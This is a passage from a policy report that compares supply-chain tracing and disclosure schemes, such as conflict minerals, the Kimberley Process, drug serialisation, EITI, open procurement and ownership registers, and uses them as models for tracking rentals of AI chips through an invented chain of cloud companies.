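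The legal research site Midpage, summarising a court case about the rule, puts the cost in the billions of dollars. Inspectors also have to reach remote and sometimes dangerous places, and between 2017 and 2021 they visited only about two-thirds of the DRC's small-scale mines. The campaign group IMPACT estimated in 2021 that legally exporting gold from these mines cost 12 or 19 per cent of its value, depending on the province. These costs include taxes and transport as well as paperwork, and give traders a strong reason to smuggle.

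In 2023 an estimated 97 per cent of the companies that filed had inquired into the origin of their minerals, and 63 per cent had reached a preliminary answer, up from 49 per cent in 2015. The most common answer was that the minerals might have come from the DRC or its neighbours, which is only a reason to look further. Of the companies that did look further, 62 per cent could not determine the source, or about 590 of the 1,017 that filed.

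The share had been 67 per cent in 2015, according to GAO (2016), 44 per cent in 2020, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021), and 53 per cent in 2022. These are sample estimates with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and GAO varied its wording of the measure. Small changes between years may mean nothing, but there is no sign of steady improvement. In 2015 about 97 per cent of the companies that investigated could not say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, which was what Congress cared about.

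To find out whether the rule reduced violence, GAO compared the Congolese territories it was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less, using data from 2004 to 2022. The basic idea is

effect = change in the most affected territories − change in the less affected ones

If violent events rose from 10 to 14 a month in the first group and from 10 to 12 in the second, the estimated effect would be two extra events a month. GAO's model also accounted for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence. GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC, but found that violence had spread, mainly to territories with small-scale gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets that the SEC rule doesn't cover.

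The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, but several academic studies are consistent with its findings. One, from 2023, found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict up to 2016, perhaps because miners lost their jobs and joined armed groups. Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to end the violence, because militias have other income. The M23 group, for example, earned about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods over a single border crossing.

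Armed groups had fewer chances to profit from tin, tantalum and tungsten mines as tracing schemes expanded. A 2023 survey found armed interference at 35 per cent of these small-scale sites, compared with 55 per cent of gold sites. Tracing doesn't explain the whole gap, since gold was always the more attractive target. The tags were also open to fraud. Global Witness, another campaign group, reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme had let ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, pass as ore from approved ones.

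AI chips are easier to trace than ore. They come from even fewer companies, and a chip keeps its serial number through every sale, whereas smelting destroys the evidence of where ore came from. A register could therefore track each chip beyond the choke point. But as with the move to gold, buyers who want to avoid a register can switch to gaming cards, which Shavit's scheme would exempt, or to rented computing time, which is as hard to tell apart as refined gold.

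The filings also show that companies can answer "we could not find out" every year without consequence when that answer is acceptable. Under the US rule of November 2026, by contrast, a data centre's failure to answer can hold up a sale of chips, which gives Dogwood a much stronger reason to press Elm.

### The ruling on compelled speech

The SEC's original rule required companies to judge their products as well as report facts about them. A company that couldn't show that its minerals were conflict free had to describe its products, in its filing and on its website, as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, stops the government from forcing companies to label their goods this way.

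The SEC won in the district court but lost on appeal in 2014, as the Brennan Center's *First Amendment Conflict Over Conflict Minerals* recounts. Soon afterwards, the full appeals court upheld mandatory country-of-origin labels on meat, giving the government more room to require factual statements. The three judges who had heard the minerals case reconsidered it in light of that decision and reached the same result, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015).

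The Environmental Peacebuilding Association's *D.C. Circuit Voids SEC “Conflict Minerals” Policy on First Amendment Grounds (Again)* summarises the majority's reasons. Companies did not make the statement to consumers while selling them something, as they do with a meat label. The judges thought the requirement would fail even if they treated the statement as commercial speech, partly because the government had offered little more than speculation about the requirement's effects.

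The title of that summary overstates the outcome, since companies still have to inquire and file. But the 2014 ruling also weakened the checking, because SEC staff responded by requiring an independent audit only of companies that chose to call their products "DRC conflict free". This made it cheaper for a company to make no claim.

A US law on compute would probably be safer in court if it required Elm to report chip-hours and customers' names than if it made Elm announce that its service was "not found to be free of military use". A court might still strike down the factual requirement, because it could again ask what good the disclosure does. The law firm Akin Gump points to an alternative that the 2014 ruling left open, in which the SEC would publish its own list of products based on companies' findings. A regulator could do the same for data centres, and the verdict would then be the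 government's own speech. Legislators could also base audit requirements on the size of a rental instead of on a voluntary claim, so that Elm could not avoid the expense by saying nothing.

### Rough diamonds

Under the Kimberley Process, every shipment of rough diamonds between participating countries must have a government certificate stating that the stones are conflict-free. According to The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026), the scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU counted as one participant. Participants voluntarily agree to minimum requirements, and each enforces them on its own traders. The diamond industry also polices its own system of warranties.

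The burden is spread across several parties. Governments pay for their own offices and inspections, and traders lose time while border officials confirm that a certificate is genuine. The EU has spent about €10 million on related projects, such as improving governance of the diamond sector and other work for mining communities, according to the *EU Statement* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

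The certificate describes a parcel and does not identify the stones in it. Suppose a trader imports 600 carats from one country and 400 from another, sorts them all by size and quality, and exports 500. The new certificate can truthfully give the origin as mixed. If investigators later learn that 50 of the first 600 carats were smuggled, they can't tell which of those stones were exported. Once a cutter polishes the stones, the scheme no longer covers them.

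The United Arab Emirates, a large trading hub, has begun to work on this problem. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026) reports that the country issued its first digital certificate for a real shipment, alongside the compulsory paper one. Officials can scan a code to confirm that the certificate is authentic and see who issued it and when. A later version, still at the planning stage, could use one identifier to connect the origin checked at import, the sales in between and the certificate issued at export. Cross-border trials are due in 2027.

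The scheme's definition is a bigger limitation. It covers only rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against a legitimate government, so diamonds that fund violence by a government's own forces don't count. Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025) describes a proposal to add state violence, forced labour and other serious abuses. Participants decide by consensus, and a small group blocked the change in 2025, the third year in a row without agreement (*Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform*, 2025). At the next annual meeting, which opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, the industry's representative asked for "a decision on two words" (IDEX Online, *WDC Chief*).

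The definition of conflict diamonds also affects how successful the scheme appears. *India to take charge of UN-backed Kimberley Process on January 1* (Hindustan Times, 2025) cites the scheme's own website, which puts conflict diamonds at less than 0.1 per cent of world production. The EU wants the definition to include diamonds linked to systematic violence by states, and says in *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025) that Russian diamonds, about a third of world production, are funding the war against Ukraine. If Russian diamonds counted as conflict diamonds, the share would be more than 300 times as large, even with no change in the trade.

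Another common figure, 99.8 per cent, is the share of world production that comes from participating countries. The Indian Express reports it as the share of the trade that participants "prevent", which is probably a misreading. The figure measures how widely governments have adopted the certificates, and is weak evidence of how many illicit stones they stop. The scheme also claims progress in countries such as Sierra Leone and Angola, but the civil wars in both ended in 2002, before certification began. Armed groups in the Central African Republic and the DRC still raise money from illegally mined diamonds, according to IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds, India at UN projects way to* (2026).

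Resellers of compute mix supplies too. Elm could lease chips from Dogwood and a second neocloud and sell time on all of them from a single pool. But computing jobs can keep a record of their origin, which sorted diamonds lose. The software that assigns Hazel's job to 64 particular chips can log their serial numbers, and Elm only has to keep the log.

The dispute over definitions is also a reason to record facts instead of conclusions. If Dogwood records only that a customer is "not a covered company", the file is useless once the US government changes the definition. If Dogwood records the owners, their shares and the dates, an official can apply the new definition to old rentals. American and European officials could also apply different definitions to the same record, without first agreeing on one.

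### Prescription medicines

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which became law on 27 November 2013, requires companies to trace prescription medicines package by package to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines away from patients. *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*, by Freyr Solutions, a company that sells compliance services, explains that each package carries a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date in a square barcode. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must exchange the data electronically as packages change hands.

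Many of them use EPCIS, the standard from the organisation GS1 that Tech Against Trafficking's traceability events also follow. Each entry records the objects concerned, the time, the place and the business step, such as packing or shipping. When a manufacturer packs 48 bottles into a case, a packing event links the case's number to the 48 serial numbers. The wholesaler can then scan the case without opening it. If the manufacturer packed only 47 bottles, every later record will contain the mistake until somebody looks inside.

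The companies do much of the checking themselves. A pharmacist who suspects a bottle is counterfeit can ask the manufacturer whether it issued that serial number. A forger who copies a genuine number may pass this check, but the same number will then turn up in two places.

Electronic tracing of packages was originally due to start in November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put off enforcement for a year after hearing from pharmacy organisations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. The FDA then granted the further exemptions below, set out in its *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period* and *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*.

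| Company | Exempt until |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2026, since extended to 27 November 2027 |

A pharmacy counts as small if its owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. If the FDA keeps to the current date, these pharmacies will join 14 years after Congress passed the law. In the meantime, they still have to deal with authorised suppliers, investigate suspect products and have access to transaction data, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) from NCPA, a pharmacists' association.

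Small pharmacies are last because they have fewer resources to build or buy the necessary systems, as Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports. The law requires the FDA to assess whether they can manage, and more than 500 small dispensers answered its survey in 2026. The replies should give a better idea of the burden, although the pharmacies that answered may not be typical. Pharmacies that rely on the exemption don't have to tell the FDA, so its records won't show how many there are.

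The delays are evidence of how hard it is to connect thousands of companies, but they don't show whether tracing protects patients. A good test would compare how many fake medicines reached patients before and after the change. It is too early for that test while the last company to handle a package may still be exempt.

EPCIS events would suit Birch's servers well. The table below compares three invented events to show where the format fits compute and where it doesn't.

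| Part of the event | A wholesaler ships a case of medicine | Dogwood installs a server | Hazel rents 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Case number, linked to 48 bottles | Server number, linked to eight chips | Nothing changes hands, so the entry needs a rental number as well as the chips' serial numbers |
| Time | Moment of shipping | Moment of installation | Start and end of the rental |
| Place | Warehouse | Cedar's building | Cedar's building, though Hazel works elsewhere |
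| Business step | Shipping | Installing | Renting, which companies would have to define |

A pharmacist can scan a suspect bottle of medicine months after the sale because the bottle still exists. Nobody can inspect an hour of computing after Hazel has used it, and the chips go on to the next customer unchanged. Elm and Hazel therefore have to record the hour when it is used, preferably in two copies that an official can compare.

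The order in which companies joined the medicines scheme would work badly for compute. Starting with the big manufacturers was reasonable for medicines because they put the serial numbers on the packages. In the fictitious chain, the company that can name Hazel is Elm, which is small and has few resources. A law that exempted small resellers for a decade would produce good records from Alder, Birch and Dogwood but would not identify the final user.

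Elm might need help instead of an exemption. Small pharmacies must have access to transaction data but don't have to store all of it themselves. Similarly, Elm could pay another company to keep its rental records in the right format.

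## What publishing contracts and company owners has shown

Hazel used Elm's chips for ten days under a contract between the two companies, and a contract can't be tracked by scanning, as a server or a bottle of medicine can. Schemes that publish contracts, payments and owners are therefore a closer precedent. They exist in mining, public purchasing and company registration, and researchers have measured the effects of some.

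### Matching payments with receipts

Oil and mining companies pay governments large sums in taxes and royalties, and some of the money has disappeared on the way. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) tries to expose such losses. Countries join voluntarily, and in each country a group of officials, companies and campaigners runs the scheme. Companies report what they paid, government agencies report what they received, and an independent administrator compares the two.

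Suppose a mine reports paying $10 million in royalties and the treasury reports receiving $9.2 million. The administrator might find that $0.5 million left the company's account on 30 December and arrived in January. The remaining $0.3 million could be a typing error, a payment entered under the wrong tax, or theft. The EITI Standard (2023) requires separate figures for each project, company, agency and type of payment, and gives countries up to two years to release them. According to EITI's glossary, the administrator investigates differences but doesn't usually audit the transactions.

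Matching has mostly found small mistakes. Ravat (2019), in *Independent Review of EITI Reports and Reconciliation Reports*, examined 30 reports covering just over half of the member countries. Many administrators had spent a lot of effort on minor differences that came mainly from clerical errors or timing. Readers often mistook matched figures for audited ones. Ravat also noted that matching is pointless where companies pay through an electronic tax system, because both sides then take their figures from the same record. Matching was most useful in a few countries with weak institutions, where no single agency seemed to have all the data.

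### What matching would do for compute

A regulator could ask both Elm and Hazel to report their rental, and compare the answers. The true figure is 15,360 chip-hours.

| Elm reports | Hazel reports | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 15,360 | 15,360 | The figure is right, or Hazel copied it from the invoice |
| 15,360 | 14,400 | Some chips failed and Elm has not yet corrected its record |
| 15,360 | Nothing | Hazel forgot to file, or Elm used Hazel's name to hide another customer |
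| Nothing | 15,360 | Elm left out the rental |
| Nothing | Nothing | Both are hiding it, and matching their reports reveals nothing |

Timing would cause false alarms here too. If the rental began six days before the end of the year, Hazel's log would show 9,216 chip-hours in the first year and 6,144 in the second. If Elm recorded the whole job on the date of the invoice, in January, the two companies would disagree by 9,216 chip-hours in both years, though neither had made a false statement. Requiring both to record use by the day would prevent this.

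Ravat's point about electronic tax systems also applies here, because Hazel's figure is an independent check only if it comes from Hazel's own training log rather than Elm's invoice. The regulator should also match only large rentals, since EITI's administrators spent much of their time on small sums.

The last row of the table describes the most serious difficulty. A mining company that has paid its royalties wants the government to record them, so the two sides have opposing interests. But Elm and a customer evading export controls would both prefer to report nothing. Matching their reports would catch careless errors and lies by one side, but catching collusion requires a third record, such as Dogwood's count of the chip-hours it leased to Elm.

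### Publishing the contracts themselves

EITI's members must also publish the contracts and licences under which companies extract oil, gas and minerals, if the government granted or amended them on or after 1 January 2021. They must publish the full text, including annexes and amendments. They must also list all their active contracts and show which are public, so that readers can see what is missing.

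Compliance is poor. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Unfinished Business* reports that 37 countries, or 65 per cent of members, disclose contracts only partially or not at all. Only ten have provided the list of active contracts. Countries also don't regularly publish amendments, so readers may see outdated terms. If Elm's published lease covered 400 chips and an unpublished amendment raised the number to 600, a researcher would miss a third of the chips.

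A list of compute contracts is easier to produce than the contracts themselves. Elm could number its rentals consecutively and file only the numbers, dates and chip-hours. If it filed numbers 1 to 40 and 42 to 60, anyone could see that number 41 was missing.

The argument for publishing the full text is much weaker for compute, though. EITI's duty applies to agreements in which a government sells public property, and Elm's contract with Hazel involves none. The parallel is closer when a state pays for a supercomputer or rents chips for its universities.

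### Whether EITI reduced corruption

Countries that join EITI may already be reforming, so a simple before-and-after comparison could credit the scheme with changes that would have happened anyway. Fenton Villar and Papyrakis, in *Evaluating the impact of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) on corruption*, dealt with this by comparing Zambia with a "synthetic" Zambia, a weighted average of other countries. The weights are chosen to make the average follow the real country closely before it joined. Afterwards,

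effect = score of the real country − weighted average score of the others

Fenton Villar and Papyrakis found that the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) significantly reduced corruption in Zambia, mostly in the early stages. They compared Zambia with a synthetic version of it, built from data on other countries. For example, if both started at 30 on a scale where higher means less corrupt, and Zambia rose to 36 while the synthetic version rose to 32, the estimated effect would be four points.

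For the first five members in Latin America and the Caribbean (Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago), the same method shows that joining mostly had no statistically significant effect on perceived corruption or coincided with a slight increase. Any improvements were small and temporary. Perceptions are an imperfect measure, because a scheme that exposes theft can make a country look more corrupt. Even so, one good result in Zambia is not enough to conclude that publishing payments generally reduces corruption.

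Nigeria's EITI body publishes what companies owe. It says the government has recovered more than $4.85 billion of the $8.26 billion listed in its 2021 oil and gas report, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. This is the body's own figure, and companies might have paid some of the money anyway. The country's financial-crimes agency has promised to investigate the companies named. The agency's chairman said investigations prompted by an earlier report had led officials to approve the transfer of over one billion naira to public accounts, according to TheCable's *NEITI*. That is about $0.7 million at 1,500 naira to the dollar, so the agency's investigations can account for very little of the $4.85 billion.

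### Following one public contract from tender to payment

Governments publish a lot about what they buy, but they often keep tender, contract and payment records in different systems. The Open Contracting Data Standard (OCDS) gives these records a common format. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *How does the OCDS work?*, the standard covers tendering, the award, the contract and its implementation, including payments and amendments. One identifier connects all these stages.

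To make the identifier, a public body only has to put a registered prefix in front of its existing contract number. Mexico City's number OM-DGRMSG-004-13, for example, becomes ocds-87sd3t-OM-DGRMSG-004-13. The prefix distinguishes contracts that different bodies have given the same number. Open Contracting Partnership's *Identifiers* uses the invented example of two towns that each have a contract 0005, one for a road and the other for textbooks. Companies also need identifiers, preferably from the official register where they were founded rather than a tax number, which can change while the company stays the same.

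Elm could adopt this method and keep its existing rental numbers. It would register a prefix, add it to each number and give the result to Hazel for Hazel's records. Under the standard, several contracts can refer to a single award, as when a city makes many purchases under one framework agreement. Elm's rentals could refer to its lease from Dogwood in the same way. If Elm filled one rental with chips from two leases, it would need to record both lease numbers and the chip-hours from each.

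### What open procurement changed in Ukraine and the EU

Ukraine moved all its public purchasing to an online system called ProZorro by August 2016, at a cost of about €4.7 million. The system uses the open standard, but the reform also made electronic auctions the default and brought in new procurement rules.

Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder (2019), in *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine*, compared about 77,000 larger competitive tenders from before and after the switch to e-procurement. They first hoped to compare contracts issued just before each agency's deadline for switching with those issued just after. That required agencies to keep buying as usual, but contracts surged before the deadline and dropped after it. Some agencies may have hurried to avoid the new system. A compute register with a start date announced long in advance could cause a similar rush to sign leases.

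They used a regression instead:

Y = α + β × ProZorro + γ × X + θ + ε

Y is the outcome, such as the number of bids. ProZorro is 1 for tenders in the new system and 0 for the rest. X stands for features such as the contract's size and type of goods, θ for the time trend and ε for everything else. The coefficient β is the estimated effect.

The gap between the expected and final price was 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points wider under ProZorro. But the reform had banned contracts above the expected price, and when Kovalchuk and colleagues excluded those contracts from both periods, the result was no longer statistically significant. Most purchases took five or six days less, though the law had also tightened the time limits. The small increase in bids disappeared after accounting for which agency was buying. Kovalchuk and colleagues also cite research on road building in India and Indonesia, where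 electronic procurement improved quality but didn't lower prices.

*The Prozorro Impact* (Hrybanovskyi, 2022) compared the prices public bodies paid for 40 common goods, rather than expected prices, which buyers can inflate. Prices were about 5.2 per cent lower in ProZorro tenders than in purchases without competition, after accounting for the date, the quantity and whether the seller was a sole trader. The comparison doesn't account for brands or later price increases. It also measures the combined effect of competition and publication, so it can't isolate the effect of publication.

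The best evidence on publication comes from the EU, which put procurement notices that were already public into one user-friendly database that anyone could download in bulk. Duguay, Rauter and Samuels (2023), in *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*, compared contracts above the EU's size thresholds with those below. After the database was released, officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding. The pattern was consistent with more scrutiny from campaigners and journalists, and with national regulators learning from the data. The larger contracts also became more likely to need costly modifications, because officials had less freedom to choose suppliers they knew to be good.

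Putting existing records into usable form seems to have changed behaviour, which is encouraging for a common compute format. But people also had to read the records. In Ukraine, a network of monitors called Dozorro had found violations in more than 33,000 tenders by December 2020, and had helped to fix 8,646 by the middle of that year, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Ukraine*. The organisation promotes open contracting, so independent figures would be more persuasive.

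### Public registers of company owners

Since 2016, most British companies have had to name the people who own more than a quarter of their shares or votes, or who control them in other ways. Anyone can search the register for free. But for years Companies House, which runs the register, accepted most entries without checking them. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, including one whose listed birth date was in the future.

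False entries were a crime, but prosecutions were rare. The first successful one, in 2018, was against a businessman who had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was. Companies House gained stronger powers to question and reject entries in March 2024, and began phasing in compulsory identity checks in November 2025. These checks establish that a person exists but not that they own the company, so a friend of Hazel's true owner could still pose as the owner.

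EU countries also had to open their ownership registers to the public, until the EU Court of Justice struck down the requirement in November 2022. One claimant in the Luxembourg case argued that publication put his family at risk of kidnapping and extortion. The court held that public access seriously interfered with privacy and was not strictly necessary for fighting money laundering. It accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on the subject had a legitimate interest in access. Several countries closed their public registers within days.

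A 2024 directive replaced general access with access for people who can show such an interest, and countries had until July 2026 to apply this part. Journalists, campaigners and academics working on financial crime qualify, and a business can qualify if it wants to check a prospective customer for links to money laundering. That might help Dogwood, though export control is a different purpose from preventing money laundering. Access by application is also less useful for finding patterns than the bulk downloads Duguay and colleagues studied.

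The ruling concerned personal data, so it is less of an obstacle to publishing the names of parent companies. EITI goes further and requires mining and oil companies to publicly name their beneficial owners. It encourages countries to set the ownership threshold for disclosure at 10 per cent or lower, but politicians must declare a stake of any size.

The United States has moved in the other direction. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, which never made the database public. An interim rule exempted US companies in March 2025. A final rule made the exemption permanent, and FinCEN will delete the information it already has about US persons (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small*, 2026). The final rule took effect on 14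 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026).

Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report their foreign owners. An investor in Shanghai who rents chips through such a company must therefore be reported, but not one who rents them through a company set up in Delaware. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). Unless they win, a chip seller that needs to know who owns a US customer will have no federal register to check the customer's answer against, even through an official.

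### Legal entity identifiers

When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms had dealings with which parts of it, because companies had different names in different databases. The G20 responded by backing the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other organisations. Accredited issuers check an applicant against official records, charge a modest fee and ask it to renew the entry every year. A non-profit foundation oversees the issuers and publishes the whole database for free.

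The last two characters catch most typing errors. A program replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and reads the result as one long number N. A valid code satisfies

N mod 97 = 1

which means that dividing N by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. Typing one wrong digit for another, or one wrong letter for another, always breaks the rule. Typing a digit in place of a letter, or a letter in place of a digit, nearly always does. The test can't detect that Hazel has entered another company's valid code.

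An entry also names the company's direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies whose accounts include its own. The US rule of November 2026 uses a similar definition of ultimate parent. But a company can decline to name its parent if it gives a permitted reason, such as that the relationship isn't public. The code also doesn't identify human owners, so it can't replace a register of beneficial owners.

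Roughly three million organisations have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), whereas the British company register alone lists more than five million companies. Coverage is best where financial rules require an LEI. From January 2018, apart from a short grace period, EU investment firms could not trade for a client that lacked a required LEI. The number of LEIs roughly doubled in 2017, to nearly a million. The rule worked because brokers had to refuse orders from clients without an LEI, including those that had ignored reminders to get one.

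Cloud companies could apply the same condition to large rentals. For example, Dogwood would not switch on Elm's 400 chips until Elm supplied a current code. The fee would be tiny compared with the lease, but someone would still have to decide whether an undisclosed parent was acceptable.

### When a standard works

Four conditions help explain these results: a duty to file, a shared identifier, someone who uses the data, and a penalty for false or missing entries.

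| Scheme | Duty to file | Shared identifier | Users | Cost of a false or missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITI | Once a country joins | Varies by country | Campaigners, sometimes prosecutors | Possible suspension of the country |
| Ukrainian procurement | Yes, for public bodies | One for each contracting process | Bidders and monitors | Complaints and corrections |
| British ownership register before 2024 | Yes | Company number | Banks, police, journalists | A crime, with few prosecutions |
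| LEI | For many financial trades | The code itself | Regulators and banks | Without a valid code, the trade stops |

None of the four is enough alone. EITI's members have a clear duty to list their active contracts, yet most don't. British companies had unique numbers and faced a criminal penalty for lying, but the numbers identified the companies rather than their owners, and the penalty had little effect while nobody checked. US law also required conflict-minerals filings, yet most companies that investigated still couldn't name a source.

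A new penalty isn't always necessary either. Officials in the EU changed how they awarded contracts after old notices became easier to search, apparently because others were more likely to see what they had done. This may not work for compute. A procurement officer can lose a reputation or a job when a newspaper writes about a bad contract. Few people have heard of a reseller like Elm, and its records would mostly be confidential, so it is more likely to respond to the threat of losing its lease than to publicity.

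Even a scheme that meets all four conditions can lose its mandate. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine let public bodies buy outside ProZorro. Competitive purchases made up about three-quarters of spending in 2021, and Hrybanovskyi gives two figures for 2022, 12 per cent and a third. Ukraine was responding to an emergency, but the US government dropped its ownership reports to reduce paperwork, and it plans to erase records that companies have already filed. A compute register held by a single agency could end the same way. If Elm and Hazel had each kept a signed copy of their rental record, an investigator could still ask for it.
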